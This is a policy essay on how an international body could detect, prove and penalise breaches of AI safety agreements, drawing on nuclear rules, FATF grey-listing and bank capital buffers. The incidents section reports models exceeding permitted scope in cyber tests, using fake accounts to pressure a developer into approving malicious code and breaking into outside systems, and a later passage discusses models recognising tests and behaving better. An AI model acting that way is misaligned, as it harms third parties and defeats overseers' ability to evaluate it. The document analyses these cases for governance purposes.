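In the United States, nuclear operators must show that the annual risk of damage to a reactor's core is below 1 in 10,000 and that of a large release of radioactivity is below 1 in a million, according to Behrens and Özcan in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*. A hundred reactors at the first limit would average one damaged core a century. Britain relies less on numerical limits and requires operators to keep reducing a risk until any further reduction would be disproportionately expensive for what it achieved.

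A limit of this kind rarely needs updating, because it specifies a tolerable amount of harm rather than a technology. But the risk is hard to estimate. Engineers can estimate a reactor's risk from the failure rates of pumps and valves, but nobody has comparable figures for a frontier model, so developers describe the risk in words. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) raised the risk from misalignment (models acting against their developers' intentions) from "very low" to "low", although the company thought the evidence could still support the lower rating. If permission to sell had depended on staying at "very low", Anthropic would have had a strong reason to keep that rating. An outside reviewer can check the reasoning behind such an estimate, but has no independent way to measure the probability.

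### Incidents

Proving that an incident happened does not require a forecast. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that, during cyber tests by AISI, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the permitted scope in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. In one case the model used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code.

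It is less clear who would have been in breach. Anthropic built the model, but AISI was running it with internet access deliberately switched on and without the cyber safeguards that come with Anthropic's general releases. A rule triggered by "an incident" has to specify whether the developer, the operator or the tester is responsible.

Whether a breach is found also depends on who looks for it. In July Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of cyber tests and disclosed three cases in which its models had broken into outside systems. The search had missed a set of records, and in August staff assembling material for METR found a fourth case, from January, according to the company's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. Moody wrote in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026)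 that OpenAI seems to have known for months, without saying so, that its agents had taken over a German-language wiki.

If reporting an incident can lead to a penalty, a company benefits from not looking for incidents. The rule must therefore require companies to keep logs and search them, and treat failure to do so as a breach itself. Incident triggers hardly become outdated, but they work only after something has gone wrong, which is too late if the harm is irreversible.

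### Failure to follow a required process

A breach is easiest to prove when a developer has failed to take a required step. SB 53, for example, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. An auditor can show that a developer skipped a test, or kept no logs, without knowing how dangerous the model is.

Developers can game this by producing poor paperwork, or by changing the process if they wrote it themselves. Anthropic's August report lists new thresholds for automated research and for biological and chemical weapons. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays a complaint that the company's current policy drops earlier commitments to slow down or stop unilaterally. It also relays the reply from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the policy needed flexibility. Both may be right about a voluntary policy, but under a treaty, a developer should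 need approval before loosening a rule that binds it.

Required processes go out of date slowly, though what counts as an adequate test will change. When these processes take place also matters. In June, METR (2026) reported that periodically assessing a whole company looked "much more promising" for misalignment risks than checking one model when it goes on sale, by which time staff may have been using it internally for months.

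A first agreement should use computing power to decide which developers the rules cover, and treat process failures as the main kind of breach. Test scores and incidents can be grounds for an investigation. A developer could still follow every required step and release something dangerous, so the body also needs the power to order a temporary halt when test results are alarming enough.

### From a signal to a finding

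Suppose a routine test suggests that a model can hack into banks and that its developer released it without the safeguards an agreement requires. Several parties should then handle the case in turn.

| Step | Who decides | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | The body's secretariat | Reasonable suspicion, such as a failed test or a credible tip |
| Access to evidence | The secretariat, or an arbitrator if the developer objects | A clear link between the records and the suspected breach |
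| Independent evaluation | Testers whom the developer neither chose nor pays | A published method with known error rates |
| Reply | The developer and its home state | A fixed deadline, after which the case goes on without them |
| Decision | A panel that took no part in the investigation | More likely than not for a mild consequence; clear and convincing evidence for a severe one |
| Appeal | A separate tribunal | A mistake of law or procedure, or a plain error of fact |

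The panel should decide by majority and exclude nationals of the developer's home state. Otherwise that state could veto a finding of breach, and the same kind of veto weakens the Financial Stability Board's peer reviews.

Access to evidence will probably cause the worst disputes, because the developer holds nearly all of it. The International Court of Justice faced a similar problem in the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, over mines that had damaged British warships in Albanian waters. The court let Britain rely more freely on circumstantial evidence because Albania controlled the territory, but it still required inferences that left no room for reasonable doubt. An AI agreement could go further and let the panel presume that records a developer refuses to hand over would have counted against the developer.

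The right of appeal also needs limits. The United States blocked new appointments to the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body until, in December 2019, it had too few members to hear cases. A government that lost a trade dispute could then block the ruling by appealing to a body that could not hear the appeal. Judges on an AI tribunal should stay on until their successors arrive, and temporary safety measures should remain in force while the tribunal deliberates.

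### What one positive test proves

The standard of proof matters because breaches are likely to be uncommon and tests are sometimes wrong. Suppose that 5% of 1,000 supervised developers or models are in breach, and that a test detects 80% of breaches and wrongly flags 10% of compliant cases.

The test flags 40 of the 50 real breaches and 95 of the 950 compliant cases. Only 40 of the 135 positive results are correct, so the chance of a breach after one positive result is about 30%. A body that penalised everyone the test flagged would be wrong about 70% of the time, even though the test detects 80% of breaches and clears 90% of compliant cases.

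Now the body runs a second, independent test with the same error rates on those 135 cases. It flags 32 of the 40 real breaches and 9 or 10 of the 95 compliant cases, so the chance that a case flagged twice is a breach rises to about 77%. A third positive result would raise it to 96%. Other evidence can also raise the chance. If a credible whistleblower's account has already brought it to 30%, a single positive test raises it to 77%.

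At 30%, the body should therefore impose only consequences it can undo, such as demanding records, ordering another test or requiring extra monitoring. It should not levy a fine or close a market, and it should be careful about publicity, since customers who leave after an accusation may not come back when the body withdraws it. Even a pause is only partly reversible in an industry that moves this fast. At 77%, the case meets the "more likely than not" standard, but a severe penalty would still fall on an innocent party almost one time in four.

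Waiting can also do harm. At a 30% chance of breach, a measure is worth taking if the harm it would prevent is more than about 2.3 times the harm of imposing it wrongly (0.7 divided by 0.3). A two-week halt to a model that might break into banks could easily meet that threshold. A permanent ban probably could not, because a short halt followed by a better test of the model would prevent much of the same harm and do far less damage. The body can therefore act early on weak evidence if the danger is grave and the measure is temporary, but it needs stronger proof before it punishes.

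All this arithmetic assumes that the tests fail for unrelated reasons. A second test that uses the same questions or the same faulty logs as the first will tend to repeat its mistakes. Suppose the second test flags 90% of the real breaches already on the list but also 60% of the compliant cases. A second flag then raises the chance of a breach only from 30% to 39%. If the second test copies the first, the chance stays at 30%. An inspection of records, an interview with staff and a test by another laboratory together give stronger evidence than three runs of one benchmark.

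Evaluation awareness can also make a negative result almost uninformative. With the original test, a negative result cuts the chance of a breach from 5% to about 1%. If models recognise the test and behave well enough that it catches only 20% of breaches, a negative result cuts the chance only to 4.5%.

### How reliable assessment is now

Nobody has published error rates like these for the safety of a whole frontier model. The closest thing to a trial run is METR's series of reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. The most relevant is *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 20 October 2026), which examines the company's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July.

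The reviewers' best guess was that the claim was true, but mainly because they thought the models were not capable enough to do such harm, not because the safeguards or training had worked. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples the company withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

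A panel could use that review to decide that a breach of a "low risk" limit was unlikely, but not to certify safety. The conclusion rests on limited capabilities, so it may no longer hold after the next model or two. The review was also fairly light. METR worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication or cut any part of the text, though it made no redactions.

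METR reached similarly mixed verdicts earlier in the year. In March, METR (2026) agreed that the risk from one model's misaligned actions was very low, but warned that evaluation awareness might have weakened the results and noted minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed. In May, METR (2026) accepted that the risk from automated research was very low, but said it would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone. Anthropic had, among other things, counted a missing survey answer as a "no".

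More access has helped, but it has not produced a public case that others can check. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR access to far more data, then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. Much of that evidence could also plausibly be read in more than one way. An international panel would need a closed procedure in which its members, or experts bound to secrecy, could read such material, though rival governments will worry about who those experts are.

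The other weakness is a lack of independence. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not, because it has too few staff, close social ties to the industry and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. The criticism of METR's judgement seems too harsh, given how blunt the October review is. But the point about authority is correct, and good intentions on either side would not make up for the lack of it, so an evaluator for a treaty body needs a legal right of access.

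### What inspectors can check across borders

Between states, the prospects for verification depend heavily on the kind of breach. Counting chips is the most practical task. Inspectors could start visiting declared data centres and installing cameras immediately if governments let them in, according to Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. Very few companies make the most advanced chips, or the machines and memory that go into them, so a treaty body could also follow new chips from the factory. (Export restrictions already depend on the same bottleneck.)

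Finding chips that a state has hidden is harder. Koopmanschap and Barten measure the size of a site in H100s, an Nvidia AI chip. A site with the computing power of 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment that satellites can usually spot. At 1,000, the cooling equipment looks like a hospital's or a hotel's, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. The 10,000 figure comes from a single open-source analysis, in which an image classifier found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may do better, but Koopmanschap and Barten do not think anyone can rule out hidden clusters equivalent to 10,000 to 100,000 H100s if a state is actively concealing them.

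An H100 chip performs at most about 10^15 operations a second. At 40% of that speed, 10,000 of them would reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations in about a month and California's 10^26 in nine or ten. The 10^21 treaty threshold that Miotti and Wasil first proposed would take a single eight-chip server less than four days. Satellites would not detect that, so a threshold that low could work only if inspectors controlled practically every chip.

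Checking what known chips are doing falls in between. Ansari reviews 20 hardware mechanisms and finds that the ones a treaty most needs are the least mature. Meters built into chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and about four more years to become widespread. Software can already tell AI training from other work with 95% accuracy in cooperative data centres, but nobody has tested it systematically against operators trying to fool it. No one has published a false-positive rate for detecting training from electricity use, so a panel could not do the test-error calculation for that evidence.

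Capability is the hardest thing to verify abroad. Scher and Thiergart describe secure chips that could run an agreed test on a foreign model without revealing the model to the testers or the test to the developer. The chips could also confirm that the tested model is the one the developer deploys. Simple versions may arrive soon, though current chips may not withstand attacks by a determined state. Even a perfect version would only guarantee that the score was authentic, and would not resolve doubts about what the score means.

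Most of the methods that Scher and Thiergart survey need years of research, but whistleblower programmes and staff interviews do not. These also work for almost any kind of breach, from a hidden cluster to a skipped safety test. An agreement that protected engineers who report abroad, and gave them somewhere safe to live afterwards, could produce evidence long before any metered chips were made.

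## Disclosure, incident reporting and public lists

Once an international body has evidence of a breach, its easiest response is to disclose the breach. This requires no power over the developer, so publicity is the mildest consequence and often the first that states will allow.

The mildest measure is a confidential notice to the developer and its home government, with a deadline for fixing the problem. A body can go further and require the developer to explain itself in public, or publish its own assessment so that outsiders see the evidence and not just the developer's account of it. The harshest measure is a public list of firms or states that do not comply. A list contains less information than an assessment, but it usually does more damage because people, such as a company's purchasing staff, can act on it without reading a long report on a model's safeguards.

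The form of disclosure should match the strength of the evidence. One positive test, which in the earlier example left a 30% chance of a breach, justifies a confidential notice and perhaps a request for an explanation. A public listing should come only after a formal finding.

The best evidence on public lists comes from finance. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets standards against money laundering, has published lists of countries since 2000 and has few other ways to enforce its standards.

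### How the Financial Action Task Force lists a country

The G7 countries created FATF in 1989, and its members later expanded its work to cover terrorist financing and the financing of weapons of mass destruction. According to *Demystifying the Financial Action Task Force*, Zerden's 2022 review of a book by the political scientist Julia Morse, FATF has no treaty and a staff of about 65. Nine regional bodies extend its standards to more than 200 economies.

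FATF checks countries through mutual evaluations, in which experts from other governments examine a country's laws and how well they work. *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026) describes the procedure. About five evaluators, including a lawyer, a financial specialist and a police or prosecution specialist, study the country's documents and then visit for about ten working days. At least 27 more weeks pass before FATF's plenary, the meeting of all its members, discusses the report. The country can dispute the ratings before then, but the plenary decides the final text. A new round of evaluations, which puts more weight on results than the last, began in late 2025 and will take nearly six years.

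A country with enough poor ratings faces a further review, which can end in a listing. In the previous round, a "low" rating on six of the 11 measures of effectiveness was enough to trigger that review. In October 2024 FATF (2024) narrowed the group it reviews first to its own members, high-income countries with more than two banks, and countries whose financial sectors hold over $10 billion. It normally spares the least developed countries unless they pose a significant risk. Elisa de Anda Madrazo, then FATF's president, said that members that meet the criteria enter the process automatically and get a shorter observation period than low-capacity countries, AML Intelligence reported.

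The grey list, officially "jurisdictions under increased monitoring", is for governments that have promised to fix their problems. Each agrees to an action plan with deadlines and reports its progress. To leave the list, a country must complete its plan and then pass an on-site visit by FATF's inspectors. Senegal came off in October 2024 after such a visit (Regulation Tomorrow, *FATF outcomes of plenary on 23-25 October 2024*, 2024). The black list is for countries that have made too little progress or will not cooperate.

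At the same meeting, FATF added Algeria, Angola, Côte d'Ivoire and Lebanon to its grey list. Algeria left after 20 months and Côte d'Ivoire after 24, while Angola and Lebanon are still on it. Monaco was added in June 2024 and had "substantially completed" its plan by mid-October 2026, according to NEWS.MC's *Is Monaco still on the FATF grey list?* (2026). FATF removed it two weeks later. Even a rich and willing government can therefore need more than two years to get off the list, long enough for developers to release several generations of frontier models.

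The grey list had 22 names in June, as FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026) shows. On 30 October FATF removed Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco, according to Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026). Reports of that meeting mention no additions, which leaves 18:

- Africa: Angola, Cameroon, Kenya and South Sudan
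- The Middle East: Iraq, Kuwait, Lebanon, Syria and Yemen
- Asia and the Pacific: Laos, Nepal, Papua New Guinea and Vietnam
- Latin America and the Caribbean: Bolivia, the British Virgin Islands, Haiti and Venezuela
- Europe: Bosnia and Herzegovina

Ghosh and Strohecker (2026) reported in *FATF removes Bulgaria, Congo, Ivory Coast and Monaco from 'grey list'* that Vietnam received a warning about the slow pace of its reforms. The black list still consists of Iran, North Korea and Myanmar. FATF calls on all countries to take countermeasures against Iran and North Korea, such as restricting financial dealings with them. For Myanmar, it asks only that banks make extra checks.

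### How a listing becomes a cost

FATF does not ask banks to treat grey-listed countries more strictly, but national regulators nudge them to do so. In its *Financial Action Task Force Public Statement* (2026), the Securities Commission of The Bahamas acknowledged that FATF had asked for no extra checks but still encouraged firms to weigh the list when they assess the risk of a client or transaction. The US Treasury's financial crime unit tells American institutions to consider FATF's position when they review their policies.

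Many banks build country ratings into automated compliance systems. Lagarda and Verastegui explain that these banks typically update the ratings only when FATF publishes its statement. A payment to a newly listed country may then lead to more questions, lower limits or a delay. In a practice called de-risking, some banks close the accounts that the country's own banks use to make payments abroad, because the business no longer covers the cost of checking it.

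The listed country's companies and banks then have a reason to press their government for reform. Bankers in Thailand and the Philippines did this, according to Morse's case studies, which Zerden summarises. The government cannot negotiate the cost away with FATF, because foreign banks impose it independently.

### How large the cost is

The best-known estimate comes from Kida and Paetzold (2021), who wrote *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* for the International Monetary Fund. They found that capital inflows fell by 7.6% of GDP when a country went on the grey list (95% confidence interval about 4.6% to 10.5%). The figure is a share of quarterly GDP, so a country that produces $100 billion a year would receive about $1.9 billion less per quarter.

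Their main difficulty was that hundreds of other things move capital around the world. They had quarterly data from 2000 to 2017 on 81 countries, most of them emerging or developing economies, of which 28 had been on the list. They also had 2,842 possible control variables, far too many for an ordinary regression. They used lasso, a method that penalises complexity and so drops variables that add little. They ran it once to find what predicted capital inflows and again to find what predicted a listing, then put both sets of controls into a standard regression:

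inflow = α × listing + controls + a constant for each country + error

The coefficient α is the estimated effect of listing, −7.6 in the main result.

That result depends on how long a period counts as "listing". The main estimate covers three quarters on either side of the announcement. With one quarter on either side, the fall is 4.8% of GDP, and with four it is 8.2%. A wide period may include the effects of unrelated problems, and a narrow one may miss banks that reacted early or late. Listings also make up only 0.7% of the observations, so a few unusual countries could strongly affect the estimate. When Kida and Paetzold rebalanced the data to give listings more weight, they still found falls of 6.3% to 7.5%.

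Lagarda and Verastegui found a much smaller effect. In data through 2024 on 86 countries, 45 of which had been listed at some point, inflows fell by 1.3% to 2.6% of quarterly GDP. For the same $100 billion economy, that is $325 million to $650 million a quarter. They also compared flows just before and just after publication, reasoning that a country's status changes overnight while its institutions do not. This comparison showed a drop of 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points. Emerging economies that were open to trade and foreign capital suffered most. Countries recovered only 40% to 70% of the loss after leaving the list.

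Other researchers have found a smaller effect or none. *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (Morse 2019) concluded that international banks moved money away from listed states, but its estimate came from a sample with only ten listed countries. *FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do* (Case-Ruchala and Nance 2021) questioned that estimate. Case-Ruchala and Nance later reran the test on 2,680 quarterly observations instead of 656, and the effect was no longer statistically significant. They suggest that banks can choose among many competing lists and can buy detailed information on individual customers, which is more informative than a country's name.

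In *Estimating Money Laundering's Costs*, Nershi (2024) compared the income of each country on an earlier FATF blacklist with that of a weighted mix of unlisted countries built to resemble it. Blacklisting contributed to a significant fall in GDP per head, but only in some countries. *Economic impact of FATF Greylisting* (2024) reports mainly negative correlations from 2008 to 2015 but some positive ones after February 2016, when FATF began to add only countries that had committed to an action plan. Investors may have taken the commitment as good news.

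The main problem for all this work is that FATF does not list countries at random. It picks those with weak institutions, which would deter investors even without a listing. A war or a change of government can worsen both a country's ratings and its access to capital. Banks may leave during the evaluation, before any listing, which hides part of the effect. Money that moves from banks to informal channels or cryptocurrency also disappears from the data, even though it has not left the country. The before-and-after comparison handles slow-moving causes better than the other methods do, but it cannot rule out a separate shock in the same quarter.

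On this evidence, a grey-listing probably reduces inflows to an average country by roughly 1% to 3% of quarterly GDP, though some countries lose much more and others little. The 7.6% figure is too uncertain to use as the basis for a new institution.

### Better laws or less crime

Lists can still work if finance ministers merely expect them to cause economic harm. Morse found that listing significantly increased the number of states with laws against terrorist financing. But Nershi concludes that political factors have mattered more than economic ones in getting countries to adopt and enforce such laws, so the threat of lost capital may not be why they acted.

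None of this shows that the lists reduce money laundering. Zerden points out that Morse did not test this and called it a crucial question for further research. Lagarda and Verastegui attach the same caveat to their own results. A list gives countries a reason to improve whatever its criteria measure, and it is easier to check whether a country has passed a law than how much money is laundered there. An AI list would probably get developers to publish safety frameworks and keep logs fairly quickly, but showing that their models had become safer would require separate evidence.

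### Who would react to an AI list

FATF's lists have force because banks fear their own regulators. A bank that handles dirty money from a listed country will struggle to argue that it had no warning. Few of the businesses that deal with a frontier AI developer face similar pressure from regulators today.

| Who might react | What they could do | What might stop them |
|---|---|---|
| Government procurement offices | Refuse to buy or renew a listed model | Departments already depend on it, or the developer is a national favourite |
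| Banks, hospitals and other regulated customers | Add checks, limit the model's access and line up a replacement | Their supervisors may not ask for it |
| Insurers | Charge more or exclude claims that involve the model | They may lack the data to price the risk |
| Cloud providers | Limit computing power or stop hosting the model | Some own shares in developers or build models themselves |
| Investors | Demand repairs before putting in more money | They may expect higher profits from a developer that moves fast |

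Procurement offices are the most promising because a government can bind them by its own decision. Regulated customers come next, since a supervisor can tell a bank to treat a listed model as a high-risk supplier. This would copy the part of the FATF system that seems to work, in which a regulator turns another body's finding into a duty for firms it already supervises.

Cloud providers could do the most harm to a developer, but they are probably the least likely to act unless the law requires it, because cutting off a large AI customer would reduce their revenue. A provider that owned shares in the developer would also lose money on those shares.

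The effect of a listing would also vary between developers, much as grey-listing hurts open economies most. It would immediately hurt a young firm that raises money every year and sells mainly to banks, but perhaps not a developer funded by its parent company's advertising profits. A listing also does little to stop people from using a model whose weights they have already downloaded, because they need no further dealings with the developer.

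### The SCSP proposal for a forum

The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American think tank, has proposed a body that would rely on this kind of pressure. SCSP's *The Forum on AI Risk and Resilience (FAIRR)* describes a forum under the G20 with no treaty or binding rules. Members would agree on standards, national regulators would apply them, and peer reviews would check the regulators. Members that did not comply would face "market ramifications", such as businesses withdrawing or investment falling.

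SCSP's choice of members is sensible. The forum would include the G20 countries, any other state that is home to a generative AI company above a computing threshold (such as the United Arab Emirates), and the companies themselves. It would seek China's participation, partly to keep China from organising a rival group.

The voting system is more troubling. States would together have twice as many votes as companies, and each state's share would depend on how many qualifying companies it hosts, with a minimum of one vote. Suppose the member states are the 19 countries of the G20 and the Emirates, and 20 companies qualify, with 12 in the United States, six in China and one each in France and the Emirates. If the companies split their third of the votes equally, the US government would have about 22% of the votes and American companies another 20%, while China and its companies would have 21%.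 The American votes alone could then block any finding that needed a two-thirds majority. SCSP does not specify the majority, but under almost any rule the parties most likely to be in breach would have the most influence over findings.

SCSP is also vague about who would withdraw business and why. It cites the effect of grey-listing on investment in Pakistan, but investors there depended on banks with legal duties to check their transactions. Without similar duties, the forum would have to rely on markets to react by themselves. Its members would need at least to commit to writing its findings into procurement rules or bank supervision. The forum would also need a wider remit, since its main concerns are misuse by criminals and terrorists, harms such as discrimination, and interference in other states' affairs.

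### What the Paris declaration adds

The Paris declaration of November 2026 commits its signatories to publish more, but it does not provide for a public list. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names the leaders of six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral AI. Others have since endorsed the declaration.

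The signatories committed to a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with shared technical standards and methods. The framework would focus on misuse in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and on models that act outside human control. The signatories also agreed to publish the "non-sensitive findings" of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository, which could hold test protocols, risk assessments and stress-test results.

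The standard format may matter more than it seems, because developers now publish different tests in different ways, which makes a missing result easy to overlook. If every developer had to fill in the same form, a blank would be obvious. A newspaper or a procurement office could then draw up its own list of which developers had left out which results, without any government having to agree on the names.

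The signatories did not define "non-sensitive". A developer that decides for itself what the term covers can leave out whatever embarrasses it, so someone independent should decide. Shared warnings are even less developed, because the joint mechanism for incidents is only an idea. The signatories also did not name a body that could record a signatory's failure to publish.

### Reporting incidents from one state to another

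Support for incident reporting is broad but not yet specific. In *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI*, Bogantes Zamora and Finlay (2026) call for clear monitoring and reporting of incidents after a model's release. They led the safety discussions at a UN meeting in Geneva in July that drew 170 countries. They do not say which states would have to notify which others, or how soon.

Nuclear safety offers a precedent for incident reporting. After the explosion at Chernobyl in April 1986, a Swedish power station detected the fallout before the Soviet Union had admitted to an accident. By September, states had adopted a convention that requires a country to notify others without delay if a release of radiation could affect their safety. The convention has no penalties, but a state that stays silent runs a high risk of being found out, because its neighbours can detect the radiation.

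AI incidents lack that safeguard. A bank in Barbados may know that someone has broken into its systems but be unable to tell whether an AI model was involved, or which one. The proof is in the developer's logs, which the developer's own government may not have seen. A reporting duty that falls only on governments would therefore often fail, as much because they don't know about an incident as because they act in bad faith.

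A workable agreement would require the developer to tell its home regulator and the affected state at the same time. A first notice, within a day or so of discovery, would contain what defenders need, such as the type of system under attack, the signs of intrusion and whether the model is still active. A fuller account could follow in a month, with a public summary once publishing one was safe. States would also need a contact point that can be reached at night.

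The harder problem is that reporting can bring punishment, as travel bans showed in early 2020. It happened again in November 2021, when scientists in South Africa identified the Omicron variant of COVID-19 and, within days, Britain, the EU and the United States restricted travel from southern Africa.

A company has the same reason to keep quiet. If reporting an incident costs it $10 million in fines and lost business, and a concealed incident has a 20% chance of coming out, concealment is cheaper unless the penalty for it exceeds $50 million. If protection for prompt reporters cuts the cost of reporting to $1 million, a penalty of just over $5 million is enough. Better detection also lowers the penalty needed. If the chance of discovery rose to 50%, a company without that protection would report once the penalty passed $20 million.

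American aviation has used such protection since the 1970s. Pilots who report an unintentional violation to a NASA database within ten days can usually avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator, though crimes and accidents are excluded. For AI, the protection should cover the act of reporting but not whatever caused the incident. Otherwise, a developer could release a model recklessly and avoid a penalty by reporting the incident afterwards. The agreement should also bar states from restricting a country's firms merely because that country reported an incident, unless the danger is continuing.

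### Publishing without spreading the danger

An assessment that explains how a model broke into a bank may help other people do the same. Software security researchers partly address this problem by telling the maker first and publishing after a fixed period, often 90 days, even if the flaw remains. An AI body could immediately publish the model's name, the rule that was broken and how serious the breach was, but withhold the method until the developer had fixed the flaw.

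A disclosure deadline works badly if no fix exists. Nobody can recall a model whose weights thousands of people have downloaded, so the deadline would only make the attack method public. In those cases, only national testing institutes and the operators who have to defend against the method should have it. Developers should be able to request redactions but not decide on them. Anthropic's redactions in METR's October assessment may have been justified, but outsiders had no way to tell.

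### Bargaining over the names

A list loses credibility if powerful members can keep their friends off it. FATF has a respectable record of avoiding this. According to Zerden, at least 18 official US allies had appeared on its grey list by the time of Morse's book. In 2022 the list included the United Arab Emirates and Turkey, a NATO member.

The European Commission did worse when it tried to run its own list in 2019. It named 23 jurisdictions, including Saudi Arabia and four American territories, and the EU's member governments unanimously rejected the list. The Commission needed those governments to approve the names, and they decided after the listed jurisdictions had learned they were on the list and had time to lobby.

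An AI body should set its criteria for listing before anyone knows who will meet them. A listing should then follow automatically from the panel's finding, unless a large majority of states votes to stop it. The body should also publish its reasons, because Azinge-Egbiri, Malala and Masciandaro (2024), in *Do Things Fall Apart?*, object that people tend to treat FATF's process as infallible although little research examines its politics and biases.

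### Harm to poorer countries

FATF's lists fall mainly on developing countries. Insight Threat Intelligence's *Greylisted and Red Flags* found only Bulgaria, Monaco and the British Virgin Islands listed from the Global North, and Bulgaria and Monaco have since left the list. Tom Keatinge of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British think tank, welcomed the relief that new listing criteria offered poorer countries but wanted higher standards for the financial centres that handle much of the world's illicit money, according to RUSI's *FATF Unveils New 'Gray List' Criteria, Easing Pressure on Poorer Countries* (2024).

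The damage can reach businesses that have done nothing wrong. Morse (2020), in *International Institutions and Spillover Effects*, finds that international cooperation on bank rules was associated with significant declines in exports, because banks in large economies cut trade finance to weaker economies. That work concerns the rules that followed the 2008 crisis rather than FATF's lists, but banks that pull back from a listed country could cause similar losses.

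Which countries bear the burden of an AI list depends on whether it names companies or states. A list of companies would mostly affect rich countries and China, where frontier developers are concentrated. A list of states without adequate AI regulation would mostly name countries with no frontier developer and few officials to spare. Their hospitals and small firms might then lose access to foreign models because of a risk that came from elsewhere. The body should list companies first, and states only if they host a developer or data centre above an agreed size. FATF's exemption for the least developed countries follows similar logic.

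It should also keep separate lists for developers that are carrying out an agreed repair plan and those that refuse one. Investors may notice the difference, given the positive correlations after 2016, but the evidence is thin.

### Firms that lose nothing by being named

Some developers would ignore a listing. Their customers may have no good substitute, or their government may treat foreign criticism as an attack on national industry. If a model is listed for being too capable, the publicity could even attract buyers.

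More publicity will not change how such a developer behaves. Listing it has to trigger a penalty that someone else is obliged to impose, and states need to agree on that penalty before any developer is listed.

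## Capital requirements, insurance and other financial guarantees

Banks face a penalty that states agreed on in advance. If a bank's own funds fall below a set level, it must cut its payments to shareholders and staff by a proportion set in the rules, without a regulator having to decide that it deserves the penalty. Researchers and lawyers have proposed several versions of this for AI developers, from compulsory insurance to a minimum amount of safety testing. They often describe all of these in terms of bank capital, although the versions work quite differently.

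### How bank capital works

A bank lends out money that it has mostly borrowed, from depositors and others. The rest is capital, which belongs to the bank's owners and takes the first losses. A bank with $100 of loans, $92 of debts and $8 of capital can lose $8 on its loans before its depositors lose anything. Owners usually earn a higher return if they put in less of their own money, so regulators set a minimum:

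capital ratio = core equity ÷ risk-weighted assets

Core equity, officially "Common Equity Tier 1", consists mainly of ordinary shares and profits the bank has kept. The risk weights make a bank hold more equity against riskier assets. Suppose a bank has $400 billion in company loans weighted at 100%, $400 billion in low-risk mortgages weighted at 25%, and $100 billion in government bonds weighted at zero. Its assets total $900 billion, but its risk-weighted assets are $500 billion. If it has $30 billion of core equity, its ratio is 6% ($30 billion divided by $500 billion).

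The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and bank supervisors, sets the international rules on bank capital. Banks must keep a capital ratio of at least 4.5% at all times. The Committee's *Buffers above the regulatory minimum* adds a "conservation buffer" of 2.5% and lets national authorities add up to another 2.5% when lending is growing dangerously fast. Its *Systemically important bank buffers* adds a further 1% to 3.5% for the world's most important banks.

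### What happens when a bank falls into its buffer

A bank with a 1.5% surcharge needs 8.5% (4.5% + 2.5% + 1.5%). The top four percentage points are its buffer, which the rules divide into four equal bands.

| Core equity ratio | Share of earnings the bank must keep |
|---|---|
| 4.5% to 5.5% | 100% |
| Above 5.5%, up to 6.5% | 80% |
| Above 6.5%, up to 7.5% | 60% |
| Above 7.5%, up to 8.5% | 40% |
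| Above 8.5% | No restriction |

At 6%, the bank in the example is in the second band from the bottom. If it earns $4 billion in a year, it must keep $3.2 billion and can pay out at most $800 million in dividends, share buybacks and discretionary bonuses. It can still lend as normal. Keeping $3.2 billion raises its equity to $33.2 billion and its ratio to 6.64%, so the next year it must keep only 60% of its earnings.

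This assumes that no country has activated the extra buffer for fast lending growth. It also assumes that the bank has other kinds of capital, such as bonds that take losses in a crisis. Total capital must be at least 8%, so a bank with 6% core equity and nothing else would be below the minimum.

Under the bands alone, the bank would need six years to get back above 8.5% if its earnings and assets stayed the same and it kept only the earnings the table requires. Because this is slow, a systemically important bank must also agree a recovery plan with its supervisor, who sets the deadline. The bank can leave the bands sooner by selling new shares.

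Several features of this system would be useful for AI. The consequence grows with the shortfall, so nobody has to choose between doing nothing and closing the bank. It falls on shareholders and senior staff, who can fix the shortfall, and it ends once they do. But the system depends on a ratio that banks calculate themselves, and large banks may use their own models to estimate some of the risk weights.

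### Surcharges for the most important banks

The Financial Stability Board, which has no legal powers of its own, publishes a list of global systemically important banks each year. A bank's score is roughly its share of the activity of the world's large banks, averaged over 13 indicators that cover its size, its complexity, its cross-border business, its links to other banks and how hard it would be to replace. A score of 1.3% puts a bank on the list with a capital surcharge of 1%, and each further percentage point raises the surcharge.

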